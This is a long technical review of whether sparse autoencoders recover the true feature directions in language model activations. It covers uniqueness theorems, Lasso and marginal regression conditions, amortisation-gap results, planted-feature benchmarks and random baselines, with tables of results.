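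In n dimensions the spark is at most n + 1, and random atoms reach this maximum. A single duplicated atom reduces it to 2. Computing the spark is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. The coherence μ gives an easily computed lower bound of 1 + 1/μ, but for random atoms this bound is far below the true spark.

A large spark makes the codes unique once the dictionary is known, but it does not determine the dictionary. Wang and colleagues overlook this in a theorem about an SAE that ranks its latents. They assume that the spark exceeds 2k and conclude that the best solution has exactly the true dictionary, without requiring any variety in the data. A dataset of only one activation vector would satisfy their assumptions, but countless dictionaries would fit it, so the conclusion would not hold.

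### How varied supports determine the atoms

Suppose every activation vector has exactly two active atoms. All vectors that combine "France" and "city" lie in one plane, and all vectors that combine "France" and "wine" lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of "France". Intersections like this can locate an atom if it is the only atom common to all the supports (sets of active atoms) that contain it.

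Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, build a general theorem on this condition. Earlier uniqueness theorems required a spark above 2k and sufficiently diverse codes, and they covered only noiseless data and a learned dictionary of exactly the right size. Garfinkle and Hillar allow noise and an oversized dictionary, and they state how many vectors are enough.

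The number comes from a counting argument. It starts with many vectors that have the same true support, with strengths varied enough that any k of their codes are linearly independent. If another dictionary of m atoms also represents each vector with k atoms, there are C(m, k) possible supports, the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. With more than (k − 1)C(m, k) vectors, at least k of them must share a support in the other dictionary. Those k vectors span a k-dimensional subspace, so the k atoms they use in each dictionary must span that same subspace. Repeating this for enough overlapping supports and intersecting the subspaces forces the atoms to agree.

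The supports do not have to include every combination. If we arrange the atoms in a circle and use only the m runs of k neighbours, each atom is still the only one common to its runs. The theorem then needs

N = m(k − 1)C(m, k) + m

vectors. For k = 2, the supports are just the pairs of neighbours.

With 512 atoms and five active, N is about 6 × 10¹⁴, roughly 40 million times the number of vectors Conjecture's team used. For the previous section's small SAE, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active, N is about 5 × 10¹⁰¹. This many vectors are sufficient, but far fewer would probably be enough. Counting equations and unknowns suggests a minimum of about 520 vectors for the 512 planted features.

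Conjecture's data also made recovery easier because some vectors had only one active feature. If 512 features fire independently and equally often, with five active on average, about 3% of vectors have exactly one active feature and point along its direction. In 15 million vectors, that is nearly 1,000 per feature. The planted frequencies were unequal, so rare features had fewer, but many atoms still appeared alone in some vectors. With 40 active features on average, the chance that a vector contains exactly one is about 10⁻¹⁶. Success with five active features is therefore weak evidence that the method would succeed on activation vectors with dozens active.

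Garfinkle and Hillar show that if the noise is small enough, the error in each recovered atom is at most proportional to the noise. They also show that no dictionary with fewer than m atoms can fit all the vectors. The guarantee weakens if the learned dictionary is larger than the true one. With the circular arrangement and k = 5, each surplus atom lowers the number of true atoms guaranteed to be recovered by four, and at 640 atoms instead of 512 the theorem no longer applies. No version of it covers a dictionary twice the true size when k is at least 2. The SAE succeeded at eight times the true size, which is well beyond what this theory covers.

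Their theorem can apply even when some codes are not unique. In one example, five atoms are perpendicular to each other and a sixth is the sum of the first, third and fifth. These four atoms are linearly dependent, so the spark is 4 and codes with two active atoms are not all unique. But if the six atoms are placed in order around a circle and the data contain only neighbouring pairs, the data still determine the dictionary.

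### Atoms that always occur together

If "France" and "city" never occurred apart, every support would contain both or neither. The data would determine the plane they span, perhaps combined with other atoms, but no second plane would intersect it along either feature's direction. Any two independent directions in the plane would give codes with the same number of non-zero entries. More tokens would not separate the two features, because none would contain one without the other.

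Non-negative codes supply some of this information if the ratio of the two strengths varies. The vectors then fill a wedge between the two true directions, and the L1 penalty favours the narrowest pair of atoms that encloses them. One edge of the wedge is close to "France" if "city" is sometimes almost absent, but both edges are far from the true directions if the ratio hardly varies.

Nested concepts meet the condition for the broader atom but not the narrower one. Every token that activates "poodle" also activates "dog", while "dog" also occurs with terriers and spaniels. Intersecting supports can therefore locate "dog" but not "poodle". If we add some of the "dog" direction to the "poodle" atom and reduce the "dog" coefficient to compensate, the new dictionary reproduces every vector equally well.

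### When the true dictionary is a local minimum

Training moves the dictionary in small steps, so it stays at the true dictionary only if no small change lowers the loss. In a simple example, the atoms for "France" and "city" are perpendicular, and the codes reproduce every vector exactly and can have negative entries. One small change is to tilt the "France" atom by a small angle θ towards "city".

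On a token with both features, the tilted atom supplies part of the "city" component, so the "city" coefficient and the L1 norm both fall by about θ times the strength of "France". On a token with only "France", the "city" coefficient must be negative to cancel the unwanted component, so the L1 norm rises by the same amount. If "France" always has the same strength, the tilt raises the average L1 norm only when "France" occurs more often without "city" than with it. Theorists often assume that coefficients are equally likely to be positive or negative. The increases and decreases in the L1 norm on tokens with both features then cancel, which makes the true dictionary much easier to recover.

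Because an SAE's codes cannot be negative, a tilted atom causes a reconstruction error on tokens with only "France". This error grows with θ², while the reduction in loss on tokens with both features grows with λθ, so a small enough tilt always lowers the loss, even if the features occur together only occasionally. If both features have strength 1, "city" is active on a share q of the "France" tokens, and a solver finds the best codes, the best tilt is about λq/(2(1 − q)) radians. For λ = 0.2, this is roughly 0.6° when q is 0.1 and 5.7° when q is 0.5. The learned atom's cosine with the true one is above 0.99 in both cases, which may be why mild correlations did little harm in Conjecture's test. The tilt is less constrained as q approaches 1, because few tokens then have "France" without "city".

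Whether training reaches the true dictionary from a random start depends on the rest of the loss surface. Wright and Ma study a simplified problem with as many atoms as dimensions, where the atoms are all perpendicular and each data vector has one active atom. The method searches for a direction whose dot products with the data are as sparse as possible. The only local minima are the true atoms and their negatives. The other points where the slope is zero are equal mixtures of several atoms, and the loss decreases in some direction from each of them, so gradient descent has no false minimum where it can get stuck.

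The same is true of square dictionaries with more active atoms per vector, given enough data and codes whose entries are independent and symmetric around zero. For a related objective based on fourth powers, on the order of n² log n vectors are enough for the best solution to be the true dictionary. Wright and Ma call the theory for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions "still developing". One result, under technical assumptions, covers up to three atoms per dimension, whereas SAEs often have 32 or more. Wright and Ma also list as an open question whether similar results hold when a method optimises the dictionary and the codes together, as SAEs do.

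Garfinkle and Hillar show that if a proposed dictionary and its codes satisfy the assumptions of their theorem, the solution is unique up to the noise. Researchers can therefore confirm a solution after finding it, but nobody knows an efficient way to check the assumptions in general.

### Which assumptions are doubtful for language

The spark condition is one of the more plausible assumptions, because exact linear dependence is a coincidence, and a slight change in the atoms would remove it. Near-dependence is more likely and makes recovery sensitive to noise. Exact sparsity is doubtful, since a token may have many weakly active features as well as a few strong ones. Conjecture's team also suggested that a feature in a language model may be a spread of directions rather than a single one.

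It is doubtful that the supports vary enough, because language contains countless combinations of concepts but never the concept "poodle" without the concept "dog". The results about loss surfaces also assume independence, which fails for nearly every pair of related concepts.

The number of features is also unknown. Conjecture tested three indirect signs that a dictionary is large enough: some latents stop firing, the loss changes little over a range of penalties, and dictionaries of different sizes agree. All three worked on the planted features. On a small language model, the largest dictionaries still had no dead latents, the loss had a flat region but no obvious peaks to mark the right settings, and dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed. The team suggested, with heavy caveats, that a model 256 dimensions wide might have more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing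 the number and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not been trained long enough.

### Unequal frequencies, correlation and hierarchy

Newer tests plant features under harder conditions. Wang and colleagues gave the features very unequal frequencies. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 32 features per dimension. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, added correlation and hierarchy at a larger scale. The table's last column gives the number of dimensions the L1 penalty would need to select the right atoms under Wainwright's threshold, if the dictionary were known and random and the features fired independently.

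| Test | Dimensions | Planted features | Active on average | Dimensions required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 256 | 512 | 5 | 68 |
| Wang and colleagues | 80 | 100 | 5 | 52 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 344 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 695 |

In the test by Wang and colleagues, even the rarest feature appeared in several hundred of the 100,000 vectors. A standard TopK SAE still learned atoms whose average cosine with the planted features was only 0.48 after one-to-one matching. Two runs from different random starts agreed with each other slightly better, at 0.57. The SAE with ranked latents reached 0.81 with less than a third of the standard SAE's reconstruction error, so standard training had failed to find a much better solution that existed.

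Korznikov and colleagues gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the planted data. They compared TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK applies the TopK limit across a batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own.

When all features were equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the vectors. Only three of the 3,200 features had an atom in the BatchTopK SAE with a cosine above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the dictionary, even though they are far outside the range where the L1 penalty could reliably select the right atoms. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this success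 to the strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

When feature frequencies ranged from about one vector in 16 to one in 300,000, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. These percentages give rare and common features equal weight, but the loss depends more on common ones. Under the planted distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. A rare feature contributes so little to the average error that representing it barely lowers the loss. This is a problem for someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour, because the missed features are mostly rare ones.

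The explained variance is weak evidence of recovery here because there are so many atoms for so few dimensions. Among 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. By a rough calculation, a random dictionary would explain more than 80% of the variance after 20 such steps, each using the atom closest to what remains.

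Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this effect in trained SAEs. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time in this way, had the best reconstruction of the five types in the benchmark but poor feature recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increased the overlap between features, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. Matryoshka SAEs had the best feature recovery but poor reconstruction.

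In this benchmark, 10,880 of the features form trees in which a child can fire only when its parent does, and siblings never fire together. The main measure of detection matches each latent to the planted feature closest to its atom and computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. The best SAEs averaged an F1 of about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic regression probes with the correct labels on the 4,096 most frequent features, and these reached 0.974. The activation vectors therefore contained enough information to detect those features almost perfectly, but the SAEs did not extract all of it.

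Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in SAE architectures and training, since the linear representation hypothesis holds here by construction. But they gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because SAEs for language models probably have too few as well. This made complete recovery impossible, so part of the shortfall comes from the lack of latents rather than from the training method. The F1 score also averages over latents, so it leaves out the features that no latent matches, which are at least three quarters of the total.

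Ordinary L1 SAEs did poorly in most of these comparisons, but they matched the true directions better than any other type when the strengths of each feature varied widely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why. Wide variation made detection worse for every type, however, because weak activations became hard to distinguish from interference.

### Random baselines on real activations

Without planted features, researchers rely on indirect measures of quality. To test these measures, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In one version they froze the dictionary, and in another they froze the encoder's weights. In a third, the atoms could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

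| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

High scores on these measures are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has recovered the true dictionary. They also don't show that the trained SAEs failed to recover it, because the measures can't detect whether recovery happened. The random baselines are also only partly random. With a frozen dictionary, the encoder can still learn to detect real concepts, and interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires rather than on its atom. An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction. Two random directions in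 Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a constrained atom can still move a long way towards a true feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Across model sizes and layers, SAE latents were about as interpretable for models with random weights as for trained models. A random network still turns different words into different activation vectors, so a latent can respond to a recognisable set of words even though the network has learned nothing about them.

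## A one-step encoder in place of regression

The recovery conditions for a known dictionary assume a solver that exactly minimizes the loss for each activation vector. An SAE replaces the solver with a one-step encoder, which can activate the wrong atoms even when the dictionary is perfect and the Lasso would select the right ones.

### Marginal regression

Suppose the encoder and dictionary have tied weights (W = Dᵀ) and every latent has the same offset −t. The score of latent j is then dⱼᵀx, the dot product of x with its atom, and the latent fires if this score exceeds t. Statisticians call this marginal regression, because it regresses the observations on each predictor separately and keeps the predictors with the largest coefficients. A JumpReLU encoder with tied weights does exactly this for positive scores. A ReLU encoder also subtracts t from every score it keeps, and a TopK encoder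 adjusts the threshold on each input so that k latents remain.

Genovese, Jin and Wasserman (2009), in *Revisiting Marginal Regression*, compared the method with the Lasso. As before, let A be the matrix of active atoms and u\* their true strengths. The scores of the active atoms are the entries of AᵀAu\*, and an inactive atom j scores dⱼᵀAu\*. For non-negative codes, some threshold separates the two groups exactly when

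dⱼᵀAu\* < the smallest entry of AᵀAu\*, for every inactive atom j.

Genovese and colleagues call this the faithfulness condition. The Lasso's irrepresentable condition is dⱼᵀA(AᵀA)⁻¹s < 1, where s is a list of ones. The two conditions are equivalent when there are two active atoms of equal strength. Both methods therefore fail in the Lyon example, where the inactive "Paris" scores 1.2 and the active "France" and "city" score 1 each.

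The faithfulness condition depends on the features' strengths, whereas the irrepresentable condition depends only on their signs. If one feature has strength 10 and another has strength 1, an inactive atom with a cosine of 0.2 to the strong feature scores 2, which is higher than the weak feature's score. The Lasso would exclude that atom at any λ small enough to keep both features. Genovese and colleagues prove that unless the active atoms are all perpendicular, some choice of strengths makes an active atom's score zero, however large the minimum strength. With non-negative codes, this requires a negative cosine between active atoms. If two features have a cosine of −0.2 and one is five times as strong as the other, the weaker one's score is zero.

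Marginal regression does better than the Lasso when the active atoms are close to linearly dependent, because its condition doesn't involve the inverse of AᵀA. Take three active atoms of equal strength, where the first has a cosine of −0.5 to the second and 0.85 to the third, and the second and third are perpendicular to each other. An inactive atom with a cosine of 0.1 to the first and 0 to the others scores 0.1, below the smallest active score of 0.5. Its value in the irrepresentable condition is about 2.4, so the Lasso fails.

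### Forty active atoms among 4,096

The small SAE from the earlier sections has 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, 40 of them active. Suppose each active atom has strength 1. An inactive atom's score is the sum of its cosines with the 40 active atoms, so it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of √(40/768), or about 0.23. An active atom's score varies around 1 by nearly the same amount. The largest of the 4,056 inactive scores is typically about 0.8 and the smallest of the 40 active scores about 0.5, so no single threshold separates the active atoms from the inactive ones.

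| Threshold | True atoms selected, out of 40 | False atoms selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 | 58 |
| 0.7 | 36 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 1 |

A TopK encoder that keeps exactly 40 latents would get about 36 right and four wrong on a typical token. By the earlier estimate, the Lasso selects a false atom on only about 4% of such tokens when there is no noise. For every active atom to score higher than every inactive one on a typical token, the dictionary would need about 1,300 dimensions, or only about 24 atoms could be active.

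Unequal strengths make this worse. If the 40 strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest score of an inactive atom is about 0.48, so a threshold that excludes every inactive atom also excludes about half of the active ones.

Genovese and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion for very large problems. They show that when atoms are random and have equal strengths, marginal regression and the Lasso both select exactly the right variables whenever any method can. But this result assumes that the number of active atoms grows more slowly than √n, which is about 28 when n is 768.

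### What separate encoder weights can repair

Most SAEs learn W separately from D, which lets the encoder correct for known overlaps between atoms. In the Lyon example, the row for "Paris" can be (d₃ − 0.6d₁ − 0.6d₂)/0.28. Its dot product is 1 with d₃ and 0 with "France" and "city", so the false activation disappears. But this row has length 1.9 instead of 1, which nearly doubles the effect of noise.

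Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, analyse this freedom in general. Accurate scores require each encoder row to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' atoms, but the row need not resemble its own atom. They construct a dictionary in which all the atoms point in almost the same direction and each encoder row is almost perpendicular to its own atom, yet every feature can be read accurately. An encoder row is therefore not a second estimate of the feature's direction. However, if all rows and atoms must have length close to 1, accurate scores require each row to align with its atom.

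Separate weights cannot remove interference altogether. The entry of WD in row i and column j is the score that latent i receives from feature j at strength 1. Ideally, WD would be the identity matrix, but its rank is at most n, and the m × m identity has rank m. If the diagonal entries are all 1, the root-mean-square size of the others is at least

√((m − n)/(n(m − 1))),

the same expression as the Welch bound on coherence. For the small SAE this is 0.0325, compared with 0.036 for tied weights and random atoms. The best W would therefore reduce the typical interference from 40 random active atoms only from 0.23 to about 0.21. The largest inactive score would still be about 0.74 and the smallest active one about 0.56.

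These figures assume that all combinations of features are equally likely. If they aren't, training can reduce interference on common combinations while increasing it on rare ones. The encoder then depends on which features occurred together in its training data, whereas a Lasso solver needs only the dictionary and x.

### The amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-step encoder, made of one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, always has some amortisation gap, meaning it cannot recover every code that a solver can. Their theorem covers codes with up to k active features, where k is at least 2, and dictionaries that have more atoms than dimensions but still allow a solver to recover every such code.

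The proof uses the scores in WD. When feature i is active alone with strength 1, latent i must output 1, so the diagonal entry for i is 1. When feature j is also active with strength 1, latent i receives an extra score from j but must still output 1, so that extra score is 0. Applied to every pair, this makes WD the identity matrix, which is impossible when m > n. Each score is a linear function of the n coordinates of x, so WD has rank at most n, while the identity matrix has rank m. An offset doesn't help, because the output has to be correct at every strength. The same argument covers JumpReLU and TopK encoders, since it relies only on latents that should be active.

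The theorem shows that the gap is not zero but gives no lower bound on its size. It would hold even if the encoder's strengths were all wrong by only one part in a million. The gap may also affect only the strengths. With three directions 120° apart and two active features, the tied encoder activates the right pair at half strength, so it recovers the support but not the code. O'Neill and colleagues point out that their result concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code. It doesn't contradict earlier proofs that a one-step encoder finds the right support with high probability when codes are random and the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary.

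### Several steps instead of one

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves the Lasso by repeating a step that resembles the encoder's. With a step size η and non-negative codes, it replaces the current code z by

ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ/2).

When the code starts at zero, the first step is marginal regression up to a scale factor. Later steps compare the atoms with the residual x − Dz instead of x. Once the true atoms account for part of x, the score falls for any inactive atom that merely overlaps with them.

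In the Lyon example with λ = 0.2 and η = 0.5, the first step gives "Paris" a strength of 0.55 and the two true features 0.45 each. After ten steps, "Paris" is at 0.33 and the true features are at 0.67. After 50, they are at 0.08 and 0.85, close to the Lasso's solution. More steps would never remove "Paris" completely, because the irrepresentable condition fails.

Fast ISTA (FISTA) adds momentum, so its excess loss falls in proportion to 1/t² over t steps. It still typically takes 100 to 300 steps per input, and each step requires more computation than an SAE's single pass. Learned ISTA (LISTA) turns a fixed number of steps into the layers of a network and trains their weights, and 10 to 20 layers can match more than 100 ordinary steps. Matching pursuit also works on the residual, but it never revises a strength after setting it, so in the Lyon example it would keep "Paris" at strength 1.2.

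O'Neill and colleagues tested how much a better encoder improves feature recovery. They generated data from 16 known features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. To measure recovery, they matched latents with features one to one and averaged the absolute correlations between their activations, a score called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They compared the standard encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer, and with sparse coding, which optimises the code for each input.

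When the encoders were trained directly on the true codes, the MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. The gap was slightly bigger in a larger test with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions. When the encoders were instead given the true dictionary, the MLP led by nearly 10%, but sparse coding, which optimises each code separately, did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than the others. Sparse coding and the MLP both learned dictionaries that matched the true one about 10% better than the SAE's did.

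These gaps are moderate, and part of sparse coding's lead may come instead from how the strengths were generated. O'Neill and colleagues describe drawing them from a standard normal distribution, which makes half of them negative. An encoder ending in a ReLU cannot output negative values, but sparse coding with an ordinary L1 penalty can.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained a standard SAE, an MLP encoder and an iterative sparse coding method on activation vectors from the language model GPT-2, each with 16,896 latents for 768 dimensions. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would fire. The median F1 score of these predictions was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the SAE and the iterative method. If the MLP did better because its amortisation gap was smaller, the iterative method should have done better too, although O'Neill and colleagues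 suspect that they trained it poorly. The scores measure how easily a latent can be explained, and random baselines do well on similar measures.

*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) compared a one-step TopK encoder with two multi-step SAEs on real activations. IHT-SAE repeats a residual step and keeps the k largest values each time, while MP-SAE uses matching pursuit. All three had 32 active latents.

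| Encoder | Explained variance, CLIP | Added loss, CLIP | Added loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 extra steps | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 extra steps | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

The added loss is how much the model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces its activation vector. Extra steps helped throughout on the image model CLIP. On the language model Qwen3-4B, 16 steps of IHT-SAE did worse than none, while MP-SAE more than halved the added loss. Vompa attributes this to a few very large strengths in the language model's codes, which matching pursuit can subtract first. These results don't show that the selected latents are the true ones, since matching pursuit also reconstructed best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark but recovered features poorly.

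### Linear against sparse decoding

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs if a fixed linear readout must recover each of m features to within a small error ε, for every code with at most k active features. Ignoring constants that depend on ε, they prove that

k² log m dimensions are enough, and (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

Basis pursuit, which solves an optimisation problem for each input, needs only on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. The minimum number of dimensions for a linear readout still applies when the readout adds an offset and an increasing activation function and only has to detect which features are present. It therefore applies to an SAE's ReLU encoder, whether or not W is tied to D.

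The k² arises because interference from active features adds up. For k active features to contribute less than ε in total, each must contribute less than about ε/k, and random atoms need on the order of k² log m dimensions to have cosines that small. Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound using the limited rank of WD. If n is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair in which one interferes with the other's readout by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that some readout receives this much interference from at least 2k features. At least k of these shift the readout in the same direction, so activating those k together causes an error above ε.

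*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a million features, 100 of them active. Ignoring constants, sparse decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000. A typical language model layer with 4,096 dimensions lies between the two.

The larger figure covers the worst possible set of 100 features. Vompa proves that for any one fixed set and random atoms, on the order of k log m dimensions are enough for linear decoding to work with high probability. For a million features with 100 active at equal strength, the calculation used for the small SAE gives about 5,400 dimensions, while Wainwright's average-case threshold for the Lasso is about 2,900. On typical inputs with random atoms, the one-step encoder therefore needs about twice as many dimensions as the Lasso, rather than 20 times as many. Vompa acknowledges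 that directions in a real network may not be uniformly random. If related features have similar directions and tend to occur together, their interference adds up more often than it would by chance.

### Combinations held out of training

An encoder trained on some combinations of features may fail on new ones. With the three directions 120° apart, this can happen to a linear probe, a classifier that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the coordinates. Suppose the probe has to detect whether feature 1 is stronger than ½, and only feature 2 ever accompanies it in training. A probe that responds to d₁ but not to d₂ is then perfect. But d₃ = −d₁ − d₂, so when feature 3 accompanies feature 1, the probe measures the strength of feature 1 minus that of feature 3. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%, and every error is a missed detection.

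Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this test on a larger scale. They planted between 50 and 10,000 features with random directions in a space with fewer dimensions than features. Typically, ten were active at once, at strengths between 0 and 1. The first feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the held-out test. They measured MCC and trained a logistic classifier on each method's codes to detect whether the first feature's strength exceeded ½.

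At every size, FISTA with the true dictionary reached an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and an accuracy of about 97% on new ones. The activation vectors therefore contained the necessary information. SAEs reached an MCC of only 0.2 to 0.5 in tests with 50 to 200 features, even with more than enough dimensions for sparse recovery.

DL-FISTA, a classical method that learns the dictionary by alternating between computing codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary, did well on small problems. With up to 500 features, its accuracy on new combinations was 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activation vectors. At 10,000 features, its MCC fell to about 0.3. In a test with 100 features in 47 dimensions, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 vectors raised DL-FISTA's MCC from 0.5 to 0.98. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 vectors,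 and the JumpReLU SAE got worse.

To test the encoder's role, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This barely improved recovery for most SAEs, though it should have brought recovery close to the level with the true dictionary if the encoder were the main problem. MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for DL-FISTA, and starting FISTA from the SAE's code made no difference once it had converged. The choice of penalty λ didn't explain the low scores either. At 5,000 features, the best λ raised MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, while FISTA with the true dictionary reached 0.95.

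The learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. At 5,000 features, their average cosine with the true atoms was about 0.2 to 0.35. The encoders also mostly selected the wrong atoms. With ten features active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, of which roughly one was correct. The TopK SAE activated the right number, but only 3% of its selections were correct.

### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

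Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning the dictionary, rather than inferring the codes, is the bottleneck. O'Neill and colleagues instead emphasise the encoder. The experiment with FISTA on a fixed dictionary is strong evidence that a better encoder added after training cannot make up for a poor dictionary. But it doesn't rule out that a poor encoder harms the dictionary during training, because the dictionary's updates depend on the codes. If an encoder activates the "Paris" atom on tokens about Lyon, training moves that atom to fit those tokens too. O'Neill and colleagues found that better encoders led to better dictionaries, which fits this explanation.

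Unlike an SAE, DL-FISTA solves a regression for each input, but it also updates the dictionary by a different procedure. Either difference, or both, could explain its success on small problems. Changing only the encoder during training, then running FISTA on each resulting dictionary, would separate their effects.

The TopK SAE is an exception that favours the encoder explanation, because with 100 features its dictionary was good but its encoder lost much of the information. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on its dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. Only about half of the latents its own encoder activated were correct, and its codes scored no more than 0.45 in the test that varied training set size. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* gives a theoretical reason to expect such cases, since even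 a correct dictionary and exact reconstruction do not guarantee the right codes.

A larger encoder does not necessarily fix this, because it can fit the training distribution more closely without learning to solve the regression. In a test with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder. It recovered the codes almost perfectly on combinations of features it had seen in training but failed completely on the new combination, assigning those vectors to the ones it had seen.

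The failures at large scale may partly reflect a lack of data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 training vectors when they varied the number of features. With 10,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature appeared in only about five vectors. They varied the amount of data only for 100 features. The poor dictionaries at 5,000 and 10,000 features therefore don't show that the methods would fail with millions of vectors, which is more typical for an SAE.

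On real activations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare the methods only by how well classifiers performed on each method's codes. Across eight text classification datasets for Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% with DL-FISTA, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the raw activation vectors. For the smaller Pythia-70M, the figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight Gemma datasets. But the classifiers learned from labels and can combine many latents, so they can be accurate even if no single latent matches a true feature. The datasets also didn't hold out combinations of concepts, the condition under which the methods differed most in the planted tests.

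## Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders and what they assume

Classical theorems treat recovering the code and recovering the dictionary as separate problems, but an SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together by gradient descent. A smaller group of theorems covers autoencoders directly and gives conditions under which the true dictionary minimises the training loss, or training finds it.

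### Early results near the true dictionary

In *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) studied a ReLU autoencoder with tied weights that minimises squared reconstruction error, with no L1 penalty. They assumed that every encoder row already lies close to a true atom. The score of an inactive latent is then a sum of small overlaps with the k active atoms. If the offset is twice the bound on the average of this sum, inactive latents almost never fire, and active ones still fire if their strengths are large enough. Under these conditions, the encoder finds the right support with high probability.

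They then prove that the average gradient of the loss is very small everywhere near the true dictionary. Training that starts there would hardly move, but a small gradient doesn't prove that the true dictionary is a minimum, and they support that claim only with experiments. The theorem also assumes a coherence below roughly 1/k². The random atoms of the small SAE from earlier sections have a coherence of about 0.19, so the theorem would allow only two active atoms. The simulations also had only one or two atoms active at a time.

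Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018) proved in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* that autoencoders with tied weights, trained by gradient descent, recover the parameters of several data models if the settings and starting point are suitable. These models include sparse codes with non-negative entries.

### Recovery when features almost never overlap

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the optimal solution rather than the training process. In its data model, each feature is independently inactive with probability S and otherwise has a random positive strength. The SAE has tied weights, no offsets and no L1 penalty. It encodes x as ReLU(Wx) and reconstructs it as WᵀReLU(Wx).

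Their main theorem covers features whose directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in toy models. For these features, W = D\*ᵀ, the transpose of the true dictionary, minimises the loss. The code is then ReLU(D\*ᵀD\*z\*), which is marginal regression with a threshold of zero. Two examples show how this code can still be wrong when W matches the true dictionary.

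| Directions in the plane | True code | Code from the SAE | Non-negative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction and a perpendicular opposite pair | (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) |
| Three directions 120° apart | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) |

The last column gives the non-negative code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce x exactly.

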